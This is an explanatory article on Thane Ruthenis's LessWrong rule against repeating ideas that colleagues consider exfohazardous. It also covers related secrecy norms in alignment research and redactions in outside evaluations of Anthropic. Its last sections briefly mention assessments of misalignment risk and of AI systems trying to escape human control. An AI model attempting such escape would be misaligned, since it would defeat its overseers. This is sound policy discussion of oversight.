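# Thane Ruthenis's rule against repeating ideas that other researchers consider dangerous

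## The post and the meaning of "exfohazard"

AI alignment is research into how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many alignment researchers think that AI more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, if developers build it before anyone knows how to control it. Some of what these researchers learn might help other people build such AI sooner, so they have to decide whom to tell, as nuclear physicists and virologists have had to do with dangerous findings in their own fields. Much of their discussion takes place on LessWrong, a public web forum, and much of the rest in private conversations between people who write there.

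On 19 December 2023 Thane Ruthenis posted a short proposal on the forum titled "Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models". An exfohazard is information that does no harm to the person who learns it but becomes dangerous once many people know it. Ruthenis proposed that an alignment researcher who hears an idea from a colleague should not pass it on if the colleague thinks its spread would be dangerous, even if the listener finds the worry absurd. The proposal is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only ideas that reached the listener solely through other alignment researchers. A person who already knew the idea, or who later arrives at it independently, may talk about it freely. Researchers also need not withhold their own discoveries because a third party would object to sharing them.

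Ruthenis describes himself as an agent-foundations researcher. Researchers in this part of alignment look for a mathematical account of what a goal-directed agent is, how it models the world and how it chooses. They tend to believe that nobody can make a powerful agent safe without such a theory. Ruthenis aims his current research agenda at worlds in which alignment is extremely hard and humanity gets a single attempt. Because he expects so little room for error, he has good reason to care about even small leaks of dangerous ideas.

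### From "information hazard" to "exfohazard"

"Exfohazard" derives from an older term, "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set out to catalogue such risks. He excluded false information and did not try to settle how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. Readers soon shortened the term to "infohazard".

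The definition is broad. Bostrom's catalogue includes both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the spoiled ending of a story. In another of his examples, a job applicant loses a post because a rival knew more. The rival's knowledge was a hazard to the loser, even though nobody meant any harm and the employer presumably gained. Trade secrets have their own heading, because a firm that loses exclusive possession of its methods becomes weaker against its competitors. Bostrom even allows that a criminal faces an information hazard, from the criminal's point of view, because somebody may report his whereabouts to the police. On this usage, nearly any secret is an infohazard to the person who wants to keep it, so a listener who hears the word learns very little about who would get hurt.

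Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research organisation in California, tried to clarify the terminology in July 2022. He wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that harms the person who knows it, such as a book spoiler, and to find another word for information like the DNA sequence of smallpox. The sequence does nothing to a reader's mind, but Yudkowsky would still much rather that nobody knew it, because it could spread to people who might use it. He also imagined a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. An individual who learned the recipe might well profit by using or selling it, while society as a whole would prefer that nobody had it.

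The difference matters for any rule about confidences. A friend who keeps quiet about the end of a novel is doing the hearer a favour that the hearer would normally ask for. A researcher who keeps quiet about a pathogen or an AI technique gives something up, perhaps credit or the chance to argue about it in public, to protect people who will never hear of it. It is harder to persuade the researcher to keep quiet, especially if they doubt that the danger exists.

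Yudkowsky had made a related point before, in an exchange with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. He wrote that English already has the word "secret" for information that one person wants to keep from another because it would benefit the other at the first person's expense. He thought a technical term should be reserved for the rarer cases in which true knowledge harms the person or group that has it. Taylor answered, correctly, that Bostrom's definition includes secrets. She added that Nate Soares of MIRI often used "infohazard" for potentially dangerous technological secrets. Yudkowsky's complaint was that such a wide definition does not help anyone decide what to keep quiet about.

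Yudkowsky had first published a longer version of his post on Facebook, where "sociohazard" was his favorite suggestion for another word. The LessWrong discussion also considered "outfohazard", a pun on the first syllable of "infohazard". One commenter thought it was an excellent retort to someone who had just misused "infohazard" but baffling on its own. Another suggested improving it to "exfohazard", using the Latin prefix for "out of". By the end of the year, Ruthenis had used "exfohazard" in a title.

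Several commenters wanted no new word for the smallpox kind. Some held that Bostrom's paper had fixed the meaning of "infohazard" and that redefining it would confuse people. One of them pointed out that biodefence specialists use the word in the broad sense. Others were content to let everyday usage narrow the term to collectively dangerous information, which they thought was more important and came up more often. Both groups could agree on renaming the spoiler kind, and "cognitohazard" was the favourite. A blogger had proposed it in February 2020, borrowing it from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site whose stories feature knowledge that damages whoever acquires it. But one reader had met "infohazard" mainly in fiction, where it already meant knowledge that harms the knower, and doubted that anyone could persuade novelists to stop using it that way.

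A more serious objection was that the technical-sounding word "infohazard" can help people cover up misconduct. Most people take it to suggest a danger to the listener, or at least one that everybody would want to avoid, so someone who means only "information I want suppressed" can use it to make suppression seem justified. One commenter compared this to plutocrats keeping other people poor by calling money a "finance-hazard". The proposed remedy was to distrust the word on its own and make the speaker say who would be harmed and how. The commenter who proposed this admitted that people could argue for a cover-up without the word, but thought the word made this easier and gave them some deniability. A sceptic argued that a word everybody understood to mean information whose spread harms the community would serve the same argument just as well.

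"Exfohazard" only partly answers the objection. It is a narrower claim than "infohazard" because it covers only harm to the world at large, which excludes an organisation's embarrassment. But it still contains the word "hazard", even though the information may be harmless or even useful to the person asked not to repeat it. Usage is also unsettled. LessWrong's topic page, *Information Hazards*, gives as its two examples a formula for cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm, the two kinds of hazard that Yudkowsky wanted to separate. The same page lists a February 2025 post with "Exfohazards" in its title, so the newer word has remained in use alongside the old one.

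### Capability insights and risk models

Ruthenis's main example of an exfohazard is a capability insight, an idea that would help people build more powerful AI systems. It could range from a small trick that gets more computation out of the same chips to a theory of what present systems lack. Alignment researchers are likely to come across such ideas because studying how to control AI requires thinking about how it works.

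An insight into how to make AI more capable fits the definition closely. It does not hurt the researcher who has it, and it may help with safety work, but it becomes dangerous when it reaches developers who will use it to build stronger systems before anyone can control them. Tamsin Leake made the strongest version of this argument in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). Leake argued that an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence, and that the people attempting the latter are more numerous and have far more resources. A published idea therefore mostly reaches people who are not trying to build an aligned one, and Leake concluded that basically all ideas about AI are potentially exfohazardous.

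A capability insight can do damage without becoming "widely known", because it would only have to reach a few well-funded laboratories. Leake, who co-founded the research group Orthogonal and also works on agent foundations, makes a similar point about publicity for AI in general. Leake thinks, without being certain, that if governments and companies hear that AI is powerful, some will be frightened and some will try to build it, and that one sufficiently strong builder is enough to cause the catastrophe.

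Two of Bostrom's categories help explain why such ideas are dangerous even in outline. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without detailed data. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already in print. An adversary has to search through countless ways of doing harm, and singling out a potent one shortens that search. Finding an idea in an old paper is therefore not enough to show that repeating it is safe.

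Whether an idea counts as an exfohazard depends on what the person judging it expects to happen. Alignment researchers call this expectation a risk model, meaning a picture of how AI could cause a catastrophe and so of which ideas would bring it closer. For instance, the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* begins its summary of MIRI's risk model with the development of better-than-human AI that pursues goals autonomously. Other researchers' risk models start elsewhere. Two researchers who agree on the definition of an exfohazard can therefore disagree about a particular idea, such as a new theory of how a mind forms abstract concepts. A researcher who believes that human-level AI requires just one more theoretical insight will want to keep the theory very quiet, while a colleague who believes that larger versions of existing systems will get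 there anyway may regard it as harmless philosophy.

The same disagreement affects what researchers want to tell the public. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd writes that people who think alignment is very hard conclude that AI development must stop, while those who think it is easier conclude that the main task is to work on alignment, and that the two messages tend to cancel each other out. A commenter replied that someone could think catastrophe likely and still consider the present way of developing AI the best available, because government involvement might make matters worse. People who agree about the size of the danger can therefore still disagree about which information is dangerous.

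Researchers cannot wait for events to show who was right. *Information hazards are risks, typically viewed ex ante* argues that an information hazard is a risk, which people have to judge beforehand from what they know at the time. A paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. So a listener who is sure that an idea is harmless and a colleague who fears it are both making predictions.

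In an earlier post, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (25 December 2022), Ruthenis argued that an accurate understanding of AI risk is an exfohazard. If governments, the wealthy or the general public grasped that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence can impose any preferences on the future, he wrote, some of them would impose their own. The result could be suffering on a vast scale, which he considered worse than extinction (hence "hyperexistential"). He did not object to vaguer warnings that more capable AI is dangerous, or to explaining the full picture to a few people such as the heads of AI laboratories.

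Commenters disagreed about the risks. One reader accepted the core of the argument but came close to the opposite advice. Governments and armed forces will probably notice the stakes anyway, this reader argued, so it may be better to have them think about alignment before they take over the leading projects. Another expected that systems trained on human-made data would reach general intelligence first and could be reasonably safe without anyone learning to point an AI at arbitrary goals. In that case, much of the danger that Ruthenis described would not arise. A third found the vision too dark, since most people want good things for humanity in the abstract.

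In that post, Ruthenis asked everyone to act on his judgement about one body of knowledge. The 2023 rule covers any idea that one alignment researcher hears from another, even if the two disagree about the danger. If Ruthenis had made his 2022 argument to those three readers in private, and they had known it only from him, the rule would have required them not to repeat it even if they still thought he was wrong.

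## How the rule works

In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, Ruthenis starts by noting that alignment researchers hold many different risk models, and that one researcher's model can look ridiculous to another. He assumes that some model is roughly correct and that nearly everyone who doesn't hold it finds it unconvincing. Nobody knows which model that is, though he jokes that he and most of his readers would each name their own.

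He then imagines a researcher who tells a colleague some claim X and adds that it may be an exfohazard. The colleague thinks X is wrong, irrelevant, trivial or vacuous, and wonders whether it would be acceptable to write a LessWrong post explaining why X does not matter. On the colleague's own risk model, the post would do no harm. But if every researcher reasons this way, ideas that are dangerous on the correct model will also get out, because they look harmless to most of the people who hear them. Researchers who expect this will confide only in people who already agree with them, and the field will split into echo chambers. Ruthenis thinks both outcomes are very bad, and that a general policy of respecting the teller's fears would prevent them.

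The argument does not require the listener to believe the teller. A listener who is certain that the teller's idea is nonsense can still see that their own secrets are safe only if colleagues who consider those secrets nonsense do not repeat them.

### Consent as a third option

A teller can try to avoid both leaks and echo chambers by asking for a promise of secrecy before saying anything. A listener who promises will normally keep the secret whatever they think of the idea. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, recommended something close to this in a July 2020 talk, *Can you keep this confidential*. He said that people mean different things by a secret. Some want the listener to hide even its existence, while others only want to keep it from one person. He therefore tries to settle the terms before a secret comes up. By default he offers only a mild effort to keep the secret's "R0" below one, meaning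 that each person who knows it tells, on average, fewer than one other. That is enough for most gossip, but it would be poor protection for a capability insight, which does its damage if it reaches a single well-funded laboratory.

A listener who is asked first has to accept a restriction without knowing what it covers, and may refuse. In a discussion under Samin (2025), *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, the commenter Vaniver observed that many people turn down secrets because the information is probably worth less than the trouble of keeping it. Tellers also forget to ask first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote in the same discussion that he almost always honours a request made afterwards, but does not promise to. He will make the promise retroactively if he would have agreed to it in advance.

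Ruthenis's two bad outcomes therefore occur when researchers have neither a shared default nor the habit of asking. His rule is most useful when nobody thought to ask. It only works then if the listener has already adopted it, so a teller who doesn't know whether the listener has would still be wise to ask.

### The unilateralist's curse

The half of the argument about leaks resembles a known problem in the theory of group decisions, although Ruthenis does not name it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the step's value contain errors. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. In one example, scientists accidentally create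 an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

In this model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If each person has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, and a group of four has about a 50% chance that at least one member makes the mistake.

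The same calculation applies to ideas shared in confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people hear an idea in private and each has an independent 20% chance of judging it harmless and repeating it. Although each listener is fairly discreet, the chance that the idea stays private is only 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten adopted Ruthenis's rule and each had only a 2% chance of slipping up, that chance would rise to 0.98^10, or about 82%.

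Conjecture, an alignment company, used similar arithmetic to justify its internal policy on such information. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. Conjecture mainly responded by limiting how many people hear a secret, whereas Ruthenis's rule makes each listener less likely to repeat it.

The illustration assumes that the listeners judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. Suppose instead that all ten share one risk model, with a 20% chance that they all judge the idea harmless and an 80% chance that none does. The idea then stays private 80% of the time. It is even more likely to stay private if the teller chooses listeners who share the teller's fears. An echo chamber is therefore tempting, because it protects secrets even if nobody follows a rule.

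Bostrom and colleagues considered several remedies. One is for everyone to pool their information and discuss the disagreement, but they noted that this fails if the disagreement is about whether to disclose the information. Another is for each person to discount their own optimism. A listener should ask how likely the idea is to be harmless given that everyone else who knows it has decided to keep quiet, because the listener's choice makes a difference only in that situation. In a version of the model where steps are as likely to be good as bad, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the step looks at all beneficial, but in a group of four, each person should act only if its apparent value exceeds one standard deviation.

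Their third remedy is closest to Ruthenis's rule. Members keep their own opinions but follow a norm about who decides, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because one person's errors are as likely to run one way as the other. Ruthenis gives the decision to the teller, which is less neutral than choosing by height. The rule applies only when the teller is worried, so it favours silence.

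In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a majority vote performs better than letting the tallest person decide and comes close to the best possible result. The model treats errors as random scatter around the truth, so the middle opinion is usually about right. Ruthenis instead supposes that the correct risk model looks unconvincing to nearly everyone, in which case a vote would tend to release the dangerous ideas. The curse therefore supports his claim that ideas leak too easily, but letting one worried researcher overrule the rest also requires his premise that the majority is probably wrong.

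Bostrom and colleagues also had doubts about their own advice. They conceded that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that it is not clear that general conformity would have made history go better. They suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on the concession. History is a weaker guide when one disclosure might contribute to human extinction, but a listener who thinks the idea harmless will deny that it carries that risk.

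### The stranger and the birds

Without an exception, the policy would let anyone silence anyone else. Ruthenis imagines a stranger in the street who announces that birds are an exfohazard and that nobody must ever mention them. It would be unreasonable for a listener to stop acknowledging birds for life. He therefore adds an escape clause, which exempts a listener who already knew the idea or whose own research later leads to it.

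The clause is meant to ensure that telling an exfohazard to someone who follows the rule does not make them more likely to spread it, which Ruthenis calls a nice property. A worried researcher can then get a second opinion from someone with a very different risk model at little extra risk. The stranger gains nothing by mentioning birds, because the listener already knew about them.

In a footnote, Ruthenis says that a listener who follows the rule is only "mostly" safe, partly because they can still use the idea without repeating it, for instance to speed up their own AI research. The rule doesn't prohibit this because it restricts only speech.

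The other is that the listener may rediscover the idea without realising where it came from. They half-remember a conversation, choose a research direction that leads back to the idea, and conclude in good faith that the escape clause now applies. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake, which they call unconscious plagiarism. According to a summary in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, early experiments found that people who had merely imagined someone else's idea were no more likely than usual to recall it later as their own, but people who had worked on improving it were much more likely to. In 2007 Stark and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when they explicitly asked participants where each idea had come from. Therefore the colleagues whose help the teller most wanted, those who take an idea seriously enough to develop it, are also the most likely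 to forget who supplied it.

### Whose worries count

The short statement of the policy was ambiguous, and one commenter on the post read it as far more demanding than intended. On that reading, if Alice describes her alignment research to a listener and Bob thinks her work is exfohazardous, the listener must keep quiet about it. The commenter called that a terrible policy, because Bob had no part in the conversation and, for almost any idea, you can find somebody who thinks it is exfohazardous. The commenter would rather use their own judgement and treat Bob's worry as one consideration among others.

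Tamsin Leake replied that the words "telling you of it" already covered the case. The listener learned of the work from Alice, so only Alice's risk model determines whether the listener may pass it on. The critic endorsed the policy on that reading but doubted that Ruthenis had intended it. Ruthenis confirmed Leake's reading and said he had rephrased the summary several times to remove ambiguities but had missed this one.

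The critic's objection can be described as the curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues observed that this happens when any one member of a group can block a step, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. The most pessimistic member then decides. If ten outsiders each had an independent 20% chance of finding Alice's work dangerous, and any of them could forbid discussion of it, there would be only about an 11% chance that people were free to discuss it. Counting only the teller's worries avoids this problem.

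The critic had also remarked that, on Leake's reading, the case was probably already covered by the more general principle that people should not repeat what someone tells them if that person would not want them to. Another commenter likewise called the rule a good and fairly standard policy for any secret. Ruthenis largely agreed, but thought that exfohazards needed a separate statement because they do not always look like secrets. Something personal that a friend confides is sensitive because the friend minds, and everyone understands that only the friend can release it. An exfohazard appears to be secret because of a fact about the world, so a listener who disagrees about that fact may conclude that there is nothing left to protect. The listener may also feel that the fate of the world is too important to leave to a colleague's mistaken scruples. Ruthenis answered that breaking such a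 confidence harms the whole field as well as hurting the colleague's feelings.

### The dated version

One commenter thought the escape clause should depend on how long the listener would have taken to find the idea alone, since a researcher might work out almost anything given enough time. If the listener is confident that they would have found it a week later, the teller can ask for only a week's silence. The commenter applied the same reasoning to cases where the teller draws attention to something the listener already knew but would have taken longer to think about. The commenter was unsure how well people could apply such a test.

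The exchange about Alice and Bob led to a more exact version. Let t be the time at which the listener would have learned X if nobody who considers X exfohazardous had told them. The listener must tell nobody about X before t. After t, they may use their own judgement, as if the conversation had never taken place.

The table applies both versions to four invented cases. In each, a worried colleague tells the listener an idea on 1 March.

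| Case | Original escape clause | Dated version |
|---|---|---|
| The listener already knew the idea | Free at once | Free at once |
| The listener would have found it by 1 June | Silent until their own research actually leads to it | Silent until 1 June |
| Outsiders publish it on 10 April | Probably free after reading the publication | Free from the date on which they would have read it anyway |
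| On 20 March another alignment researcher, who sees no danger, mentions it | Silent, on a literal reading | Free from 20 March |

The two versions agree about an idea that the listener already knew. But the colleague may also have said that this idea is the missing piece of a powerful AI system. The listener has heard that separate claim (an attention hazard in Bostrom's catalogue) only from the colleague, and should keep it private under either version.

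In the June case, a listener who has heard the answer may stop looking for it. Their own research then never reaches it, so the original clause keeps them silent indefinitely about something they could otherwise have published in June. A worried researcher could exploit this by confiding in anyone close to the same discovery. The dated version prevents this because the obligation ends on 1 June whether or not the listener does the work. If the conversation instead points the listener in the right direction and their research reaches the idea on 1 May, the original clause seems to release them then, as Ruthenis feared in his footnote. The dated version is stricter and keeps them silent until 1 June.

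Publication on 10 April makes t earlier only if the listener would have seen the paper. If it appears on a site they read every morning, they can repeat the idea that day, but if it appears in a journal they never open, the date remains 1 June. The original clause is less clear, since Ruthenis mentions prior knowledge and the listener's own research but not reading. It also refers to knowledge that comes exclusively from other alignment researchers, so if the 10 April paper were by an alignment researcher, a literal reader might stay silent about something anyone could look up, which Ruthenis can hardly have intended.

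The versions differ most in the case of the second teller. After 20 March the listener has heard the idea from two people, but both are alignment researchers, so on a literal reading the original clause still applies. Leake's principle that the teller's risk model decides does not help when two tellers disagree. Under the dated version the listener is free to repeat the idea, because the unworried researcher would have told them anyway. This assumes that the second conversation did not depend on the first. If the subject came up only because the listener asked a question based on what they had already been told, t does not change. A weakness of the dated version is that one person who breaks a confidence releases everyone they tell, provided that person sees no danger in the idea.

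If two people tell a listener the same idea and both are worried about it, the listener has to imagine that neither of them spoke. Otherwise the listener could say of each conversation that they would have known the idea anyway from the other, and a second warning would free them to repeat it.

The dated version thus fits Ruthenis's aim better than his own clause does, but it requires the listener to estimate t after hearing the idea, which people do badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to find something more predictable once one knows it. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on simulation training, describes how people convince themselves that they would have known the solution to a problem even if nobody had told them. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* reports that the bias occurs even when experimenters explicitly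 ask people to ignore what they now know.

Patent law is a close parallel because whoever judges a patent has to decide whether the invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) found experimentally that hindsight distorted these decisions more than other legal judgments, and that warning jurors about the bias did not help. A listener estimating t has the same task and also has an interest in the result. They are likely to choose too early a date, which lets the idea out sooner than if the teller had said nothing.

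The teller and listener could avoid the estimate by agreeing on a fixed date when they talk. In the discussion after Raemon's talk, Ben Pace said he was much more likely to agree to keep a secret for three months than for four years or forever. A fixed date will rarely match t, but both people can check whether it has passed.

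## Publication norms in alignment research and AI companies

Ruthenis's rule applies to people who hear someone else's idea, while most other norms about dangerous ideas in AI research apply to the idea's author. Alignment researchers had argued about norms for authors for at least three years before he wrote. The two kinds of norm depend on each other, because an author who withholds an idea usually still has to show it to someone, if only to find out whether it is any good, and then relies on the listener's discretion. Norms for authors differ in who makes the decision, whose risk model counts and how many people may hear the idea.

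### Kosoy, Wentworth and Conjecture

In September 2020 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy posted "Needed: AI infohazard policy". Kosoy asked which results alignment researchers should publish, what they should do with the rest and whom they should consult, but did not propose a policy. Some organisations probably had internal answers but did not share them, so each might act sensibly on its own while the field as a whole did badly. Kosoy expected the right answer to change over time. In Kosoy's view, most results should be published while no single group can build safe AI alone, but once one group might plausibly do so, it has a stronger reason for secrecy.

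In the comments, Kosoy suggested rating a result by how much of a missing ingredient of advanced AI it supplies, how close it is to a practical method, and how much it would surprise the field. But a list of missing ingredients might itself be dangerous to publish. One commenter wanted the wider machine-learning community to help write any guidelines, since they would affect its work. Kosoy refused because alignment researchers might need to withhold results from that community, so the policy would have been based only on alignment researchers' models of the risks.

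Another commenter proposed a way to calculate whether publishing a paper helps. Suppose that research can be measured in units that add up, and that dangerous AI arrives when capabilities research reaches a total of *C*. Things go well only if alignment research has reached some unknown total by then. If the rest of the world produces *r* units of alignment research for each unit of capabilities research, it will have produced *rC* units of alignment research by that date. A paper that adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities brings the date forward, so the rest of the world contributes only *r*(*C* − *c*). The new alignment total is *a* + *r*(*C* − *c*), which is greater than *rC* if *a*/*c* is greater than *r*. With an invented *r* of 0.1, a paper that adds one unit of alignment and five of capabilities is an improvement, because 1/5 is greater than 0.1.

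Kosoy replied that an author whose work usually does far better than r should hold back a result that does only slightly better, because publishing it would bring the date forward and leave less time for the author's own better papers. John Wentworth, who studies how minds form abstractions, later doubted the whole approach, because it works only if one piece of progress can substitute for another and because beating the average does not guarantee survival.

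Wentworth's own proposal, "Principles of Privacy for Alignment Research" (July 2022), argued that by default nobody cares about a theoretical idea. Most clever-sounding ideas fail in practice and the rest take months to apply, so people who build AI systems sensibly ignore theory until somebody demonstrates that it works. Wentworth concluded that authors can publish most theory openly if they avoid impressive demonstrations and are not well known outside alignment. He found it awkward that authors would then have to stay obscure, since later fame would send readers back to their early work.

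He was much stricter about an idea that would immediately make AI more capable. He thought the author should not publish it and perhaps should tell nobody, because even a few people trying it might produce the demonstration that spreads it. In most cases, he expected this secrecy to last only until the author had tested the idea on a small problem and found out whether it mattered. The author makes all these decisions using their own risk model.

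Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers. He argued that someone who is trying to build the first rocket and needs heat-resistant tiles will ignore newspaper stories about fast trains and search the obscure literature on tiles. A pioneer in AI might search for alignment theory in the same way. Wentworth largely conceded the point, since there was so little technical work on abstraction that anyone looking for it could easily find his. Another commenter thought that relying on obscurity was self-defeating, because alignment research can't help unless the people who build AI eventually use it.

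Two days after Wentworth's post, Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which replaced an individual author's judgement with a procedure. It covers only information that would speed up the development of human-level AI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. The policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, and a private one only with named groups, which can include other organisations. A coordinator, at that time the chief executive Connor Leahy, knows every secret. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy must justify any refusal. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including senior managers, faces immediate dismissal.

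Conjecture's policy makes it much harder to release information than to restrict it. All of a project's members and the coordinator must agree to move it from secret to private. Making it public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Wentworth, among others, for that group. A single worried member can therefore block publication, whereas Ruthenis gives that power only to the person who shared the idea. One reader complained that the document described a process without explaining how to tell whether an idea was dangerous, which it left mostly to the coordinator and the project leaders.

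Conjecture's policy also forbids employees to reveal that the company uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster. Ruthenis's escape clause would let a listener who had read about the technique discuss it, but Conjecture worried about drawing extra attention to it. Silence can attract attention too. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he cited this when he urged Stalin to build a bomb. Conjecture asks its staff not to volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but to admit it and explain why if somebody asks directly.

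### Leake's case for publishing almost nothing

In May 2024 Leake asked authors to go much further and share nearly all ideas about AI only with trusted alignment researchers. The test was whether an idea helps alignment more than capabilities, and Leake thought almost nothing passes. Leake cited the difficulty of alignment and the small number of people working on it. Leake also argued that any design for an aligned AI is only a few changes away from an unaligned one, so research that helps with the first nearly always helps with the second. Leake added that people who understand the danger are probably better at working out what they need, so they gain less from each published idea than the developers do.

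In the arithmetic from the discussion of Kosoy's post, r is small if alignment researchers are rare, so a paper can do much more for capabilities than for alignment and still be better than average. If both groups made equal use of every published idea, a typical paper would come out at about r, neither helping nor hurting. Leake's conclusion therefore depends less on the number of researchers in each group than on the claim that developers get more out of each idea. It also depends on a claim the arithmetic leaves out, that alignment takes more steps that must be done one after another, so lost time sets it back more.

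Leake also rejected Wentworth's exceptions. Wentworth thought it was usually fine to repeat an idea that was already public, because an idea that had failed to spread was unlikely to start now. Leake replied that being public is a matter of degree, and that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it to 87%. In Leake's view, even an author with tiny influence should avoid pushing in the wrong direction. The two disagreed about how often developers pick up ideas from obscure posts, and neither offered data. Leake admitted that alignment researchers had no established system for sharing ideas privately, but said that until they did, authors should tell nobody, and that anyone who found this too hard should stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game.

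### Ruthenis's own research agenda

Ruthenis publishes more than Leake would like. In September 2025 he posted his *Research Agenda*, a plan to build a "world-model". This would be a body of knowledge that people could read, powerful enough to help solve alignment but with no goals of its own. From a pool of $500, he offered $5 to $100 to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind or suggested a useful paper or idea. He also asked for funding, which is hard to get without describing the work.

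The plan relies on finding a very compact description of a large body of data, and a method for doing that could also make AI more capable. In a footnote to the bounties, Ruthenis asked readers to write to him privately if their information seemed exfohazardous, citing specific ideas about powerful compression algorithms as an obvious example. He added in the comments that nobody should openly publish detailed sketches of such algorithms. When a reader asked how he would protect his own, he said he would share them only with people who understood the risk, could keep quiet and would contribute something useful. He pointed out that companies manage to keep commercial secrets. The reader answered that AI researchers were notoriously bad at keeping secrets, and expected that the people running OpenAI and Anthropic would have said much the same as Ruthenis when they started.

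Ruthenis uses his own risk model to decide what to publish. Anyone can read the outline, but only a few people may see the methods. Leake would probably object to publishing the outline too, because it shows developers where to look, even if it includes a warning about the danger.

This rule prevents readers from checking the arguments it keeps private, as happened in the same discussion. One commenter, who had worked on getting computers to write programs from examples, could not see what advantage Ruthenis had over that field. Ruthenis thought it unwise to explain his advantage in public. He promised to answer by private message and asked the commenter to report afterwards how convincing the reasons were, so that other readers would have a second opinion.

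### What AI companies withhold

Outside evaluators now do a similar job for AI companies, with much more at stake. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It instead lets outsiders examine the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

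The company still controls what the public sees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a smaller METR review that began before the new arrangement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from an internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing.

Anthropic made much heavier use of its right to redact in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that the company had probably about doubled how fast it was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this confidential material might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic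 had redacted evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

In Ruthenis's terms, Anthropic was the teller and METR the listener. METR kept the confidence under an agreement made in advance, and Ruthenis would want a colleague to do the same without one. But information that speeds up a rival is both a trade secret and a capability insight, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic was protecting the world or its own lead. The redactions also matter more because, as METR noted, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

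In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa gives an example of what such control can conceal. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. That number seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build anything, but it changes the impression the public statement gave. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning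 threshold.

Ezell and Bucknall warned in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025) that AI firms may have reasons to conceal or distort evidence of risk. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, they describe how firms influence which research gets done and how much people trust the results, restrict who sees them, and avoid acknowledging the risks. Their remedies include outside risk assessments, weaker confidentiality protections and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic has adopted a form of outside assessment while keeping its confidentiality. The history is a good reason not to let a firm alone decide what to redact, though it doesn't show that any particular redaction was dishonest.

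Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that verdicts from outside auditors can replace public evidence while the science is immature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors must therefore rely on judgement, and the field cannot develop safety standards from judgements that nobody else can examine.

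### Threat models in training data

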